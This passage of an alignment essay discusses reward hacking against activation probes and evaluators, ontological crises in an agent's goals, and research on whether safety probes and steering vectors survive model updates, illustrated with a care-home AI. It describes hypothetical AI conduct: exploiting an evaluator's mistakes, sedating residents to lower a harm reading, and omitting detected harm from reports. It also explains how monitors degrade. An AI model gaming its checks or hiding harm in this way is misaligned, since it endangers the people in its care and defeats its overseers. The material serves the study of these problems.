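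In both experiments, the reward came from activations that training didn't change. Cundy and Gleave's probe finished labelling before preference learning began, and Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model. The experiments therefore show what can happen when a model's behaviour adapts to a read-out, but they don't test whether a probe remains accurate when the reward comes from the activations of the model being trained.

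A frozen copy that processes only the newer AI's reports can't measure what that AI has inferred but not reported. The care home's staff wanted an internal reading because the AI might have detected harm that it left out of its reports. They could give the copy the same records and camera footage, but it would then have to detect the harm by itself.

### Agents that search for high ratings

Some alignment researchers argue against building an AI whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. In the designs they criticise, one part of the AI proposes plans and another rates them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan will produce. The proposing part searches for highly rated plans, whether they would really produce many diamonds or the evaluator merely overrates them. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at finding the evaluator's mistakes.

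This can happen even if the AI never tampers with the evaluator, which might be just a mathematical function. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help much, because even an evaluator of plans for planting flowers would make some mistakes, and a wide enough search would find them. The designers would have to build an evaluator that correctly judges every plan a very clever AI could think of, including plans devised to fool it, and the critics think nobody will manage this.

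They illustrate the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or make him care about working hard. While he is young, he behaves much the same either way. Once he is cleverer than his mother, a boy who cares about her ratings will find and use ways to raise them without working. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use these tricks, because they would not get any work done.

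On this view, an agent that values the thing itself has no reason to fool its own evaluator. It still compares plans and can overrate one by accident. But if it can think about its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it, since acting on a mistake would produce fewer diamonds. Byrnes's moon lover would refuse to be deceived for the same reason. Defenders add that such values don't have to be perfect, since someone who prefers pink diamonds and someone who prefers white ones would both make diamonds.

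Opponents reply that this moves the problem to the point where people instil the value. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing them, the AI may come to value pictures. It will then pursue them with all its ability, without fooling itself. If it learns to value pretty, transparent stones, it may fill the world with quartz. It is also not obvious that valuing something directly ends the search for errors. An AI that wants to make diamonds with fewer resources will consider how much impurity a diamond can contain, and may gradually stretch its own concept. The AI would regard this as a clever improvement, though it could be a disastrous mistake from the programmers' point of view.

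The two sides agree that an AI with the right values would be safer than one that tries to get high ratings. They disagree about whether instilling those values is easier than building an evaluator that the AI can't exploit. The probe experiments don't settle this, because the models learned from a score and nobody established what they valued afterwards.

In the care home, the AI's choice depends partly on how it uses the concept that people have located. Suppose night checks would lead to a harm of 5, and the AI's harm direction correctly reads 5. Heavily sedating the residents would lead to a harm of 10, but the direction reads only 1 because calm residents in the training data were usually well. An AI that aims for low readings will sedate the residents even if it knows that falls and infections will follow. If the AI instead aims to reduce harm, it will reject sedation as long as it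 connects those falls and infections with harm. Otherwise it will also sedate them, though without intending to deceive anyone. An AI whose search ranks plans only by the reading, as in the retargeting formula, will choose sedation regardless of what else it knows.

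## What happens when the system's concepts change

The care home's staff might find a direction that tracks harm and get the AI to act on it, but they would have found it in one network at one time. Developers retrain AIs and replace them with newer ones, and some AIs keep learning while they work. After any of these changes, the old direction may track something else or nothing. Theorists studied this problem in idealised agents long before anyone could test it on neural networks.

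### Translating a goal into a new model

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may no longer refer to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so the goal has no clear meaning.

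His solution is to translate states of the new model back into states of the old one. Suppose $U_0(t)$ is the value of each state $t$ in the old model, and $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to $t$. The value of the new state is then

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc ignores the names of the states and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Someone should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, using a second map $\psi$, and both models should predict similar sensory inputs. If $T^x$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ contains the probabilities of each sensory input, the aim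 is to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences between matching columns.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map that de Blanc's program found was this:

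| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the new right end gets a value of 1, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. The correct location is less clear if the goal was to stand in the old location 3, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, because those descriptions refer to different places in the longer corridor. The map gives location 3 a value of about 0.5 and location 4 a value of 1, so the agent stands one step from the right end. That would be the wrong place if the programmer meant the distance from the left, and neither model includes information about which distance the programmer meant.

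De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Even for the corridor, his program found several solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. He also assumes that a programmer wrote the old model by hand and understands it, which is not true of a neural network.

### When a valued category comes apart

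Arbital's article on the diamond maximiser calls the same step utility rebinding. Without rebinding, an agent whose goal counts only basic carbon atoms gives the same value to all universes made of protons and neutrons, however much diamond they contain. It therefore behaves as if it were certain that such universes are impossible. It plans for the tiny chance that it lives in some other kind of universe, even though nearly all the evidence suggests otherwise.

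After the agent rebinds its goal to nuclei with six protons, it still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. A method like de Blanc's would decide by prediction, and would probably count carbon-14 because it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12. That may be good enough for a goal about diamonds.

The article's example of chimpanzees shows why it may not be good enough for values. People are used to caring about whole human minds, but minds turn out to have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language, the ability to put sentences inside other sentences.

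Suppose an AI has to redefine "person" in terms of planning, empathy and language. It could require only planning and empathy, or it could require all three. Both definitions include a typical human adult and exclude a stone, so the familiar cases don't favour either. But the second excludes chimpanzees, which the first includes, and it would also exclude a care home resident who has lost her language to dementia. An AI that chose a definition because it was simpler or predicted better would be deciding a moral question without having been asked to.

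The article suggests that researchers might handle clear and doubtful cases separately. A formula could map "carbon" to at least carbon-12, while the AI could identify the doubtful cases and ask people about them.

### How people would want to revise their concepts

People go through ontological crises too. The Arbital article gives the example of someone who learns that everything consists of atoms and wonders whether that leaves any room for love. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases. Demski goes further, arguing in a comment on Wentworth's original post that nobody should impose a method of translation from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to revise their concepts.

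He argues that an AI has to learn the human prior, the set of probabilities a person starts from before seeing the evidence, as well as human values. An AI that had a person's exact utility function but believed the moon was made of blue cheese could make plans that the person has good reason to distrust, so the person would want the AI to use their prior. This need not make the AI less capable. If the person would come to trust the AI's better model, an AI that reasoned from the person's prior would come to trust it too.

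Many readers disliked an earlier version of this idea because people's actual beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior that people would endorse on reflection. Similarly, the AI should learn how people think they ought to revise their concepts, which may differ from how they usually revise them. In his own version of *The Pointers Problem*, he allows that this could mean dropping a variable such as depression and expressing the value in new terms.

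It may be hard to find out what people would endorse. A commenter on that post gave the example of people who light incense for ghosts. They may do it for the ghosts, to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, the AI has to work out which of the other reasons matter to them, but their behaviour so far is consistent with all of these reasons.

Wentworth partly disagrees, because he thinks there probably is a general way to find correspondences between models, as long as it can report an error when a concept, such as ghosts, has no counterpart, instead of returning a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as he expects, such errors should be fairly rare. But he agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle them, and that other parts of the system could be slightly wrong too. He would want a better philosophical understanding of the problem before he felt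 confident.

Wentworth's error reports would help with ghosts, but less with chimpanzees, because "person" has several counterparts in the new model. De Blanc's map shows some sign of this problem in the corridor example, where it divides location 3 between two old locations. But a definition of "person" could fit every familiar case perfectly and show no such sign.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, sketched a formal version of the problem in a review of Wentworth's post. The person has a rough model whose states carry the values, such as "resident harmed" and "resident well". This model leaves open much of how the states change. Each detailed hypothesis about the world has its own states, and a map $\iota$ from these to the rough ones. The value of a detailed state $s$ is then

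$$r'(s) = r(\iota(s))$$

where $r$ gives the values of the rough states. For example, a hypothesis that distinguishes fractures from bruises comes with a map showing which of them count as harm. The agent never has to translate its goal after a discovery, because every hypothesis it can consider already includes a translation. In return, it must always fit the world into the rough model.

Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to use the person's prior. The AI could still do better than the person because it would have different sources of information and a computer, which would in effect let it consider more hypotheses. Kosoy leaves open how well such an agent could learn when several hypotheses predict the same observations. Two hypotheses might agree about everything that happens to a resident tied to her chair but map those events to different rough states, in which case no amount of observation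 would show the AI which map to use.

### Guidance in a weaker mind's concepts

These proposals all try to preserve human concepts in some form, which could handicap an AI that understands far more than people do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by imagining humans who have been successfully aligned to do what ants want, according to the ants' own concepts.

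In one scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. When a disease strikes, they don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond these tasks. In another, they have identified a deadly fungus but are only allowed to take actions that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, but never take any ants into space because that would change the ant hill.

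In another scenario, closer to Demski's proposal, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, since an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

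The analogy applies only to an AI that is vastly more intelligent than people. Conitzer grants that if the gap were smaller, people could, with a lot of effort and help, still contribute usefully to decisions. He also accepts that some of the restricted outcomes may be tolerable. If the care home's AI discovered a new route of infection, it could explain this to the staff, who, unlike the ants with the fungus, could extend their concept of harm to cover it.

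### Old probes on updated models

Developers' updates to current networks are much less dramatic, but they can still break a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, then updated the models in up to 12 ways without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe.

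Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights caused a drop that large in 43% of tests, or 54% when Duan compressed the model first. The AUROC was below 0.70 after about one in seven of the fine-tuning tests.

Large falls were much more common for some concepts than for others. Across all the updates, they occurred in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. The median fall for harmful requests was only 0.024, but at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, the median probe's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points.

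The updated models still contained the information. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The old probes then ran on the translated activations, much as de Blanc's agent applies its old utility function to translated states.

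This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70, a lenient standard that many results far exceeded. For example, the probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned almost exactly to their original level.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that what seem to be larger updates did hardly any damage to probes. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model, and a model that had learned to reason from 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original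 set of requests, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

A probe can still work after a concept's direction turns, because movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't change its score. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers, and safe and unsafe requests have average activations of (0, 0) and (1, 0). After an update, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 0.58). The direction between them has turned by 30 degrees, but the average scores are the same. In Tsatsos's experiments, the size of the turn did not predict how the AUROC would change, so comparing directions can't replace testing the probe.

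The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that contain the same alarming words, and Duan used it for the most durable of the four kinds of probe. Still, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes clearly deteriorated after researchers fine-tuned models to refuse requests, so a probe's durability depends on the type of update as well as the concept.

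A probe that still ranks requests correctly may also need a new threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the reasoning models. These mistakes suggest that the probes partly track how harmful a request sounds. The fault carried over from one model to the next, so the fact that a probe still works on a new model is not evidence that it tracks the right thing.

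Training can also make information harder to read, even with a new probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The performance of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining avoided only about half of the loss. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. It barely changed the activations of the models that Tsatsos checked in a preliminary test.

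### Features and steering vectors

The names people gave a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features also need to remain accurate. Tsatsos describes two studies of SAEs trained on base models and applied to chat models. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. On Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But on an early Gemma model, the base model's SAE reconstructed the activations poorly.

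Galichin and colleagues found in 2026 that SAEs from base models reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The old features were still relevant but became active in different patterns, which could make their names misleading. If the feature named "harm to residents" began to respond to complaints as well, the SAE might still reconstruct the activations accurately. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses such changes as a diagnostic. It describes fine-tuning a small Gemma model on four tasks while keeping the original SAE fixed, so any change in a feature's activity had to come from the model.

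Steering vectors seem to transfer less reliably than probes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared directions for refusal before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The direction changed, and the base model's direction had only limited success on the assistant models. Earlier research had shown that directions transfer from the assistant to the base model, but people who locate a concept before further training need the old direction to work on the newer model.

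Transfer between unrelated models shows a similar difference. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using neutral text, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if that probe had an AUROC of 0.97, keeping 85% would mean

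$$0.5 + 0.85 \times (0.97 - 0.5) \approx 0.90$$

Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance.

Reliable transfer would be useful to developers. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposed finding steering vectors in a small model and mapping them to a larger one from the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested this kind of transfer on two Gemma models, using vectors that change the language of a reply. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so success with one concept is weak evidence that another will transfer.

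### Inspecting the system again

Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning, but doing only spot checks after compression. The care home's developers would need to run the old harm probe on labelled cases, realign or retrain it if it had deteriorated, and choose a new threshold. They would have to test steering separately. Duan also built a tool to predict which probes are most likely to fail. It can help developers decide what to check first, but it can't replace the checks. An AI that learns continuously has no natural points for these checks, so its developers would have to decide how much it may learn between them.

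These experiments used the same labels before and after each update, so they did not test what happens when a category people value splits into two. Realignment could hide such a change. Suppose the care home's old AI represented any distress as 1, while the updated AI represents distress that passes by morning as (1, 0) and distress that lasts as (0, 1). A map that adds the two numbers translates both into 1, so the old probe works perfectly on the old labels. The staff would not learn that the AI now distinguishes between the two kinds of distress, which they might care about.

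De Blanc's requirement that translation work in both directions would reveal the problem, because nobody can tell from a 1 which kind of distress it was. Developers could fit a second map from the old activations to the new ones and check which differences between harmful cases it fails to reproduce. Many of these differences would be unrelated to harm, so people would have to examine them and decide which ones should change what they count as harm.
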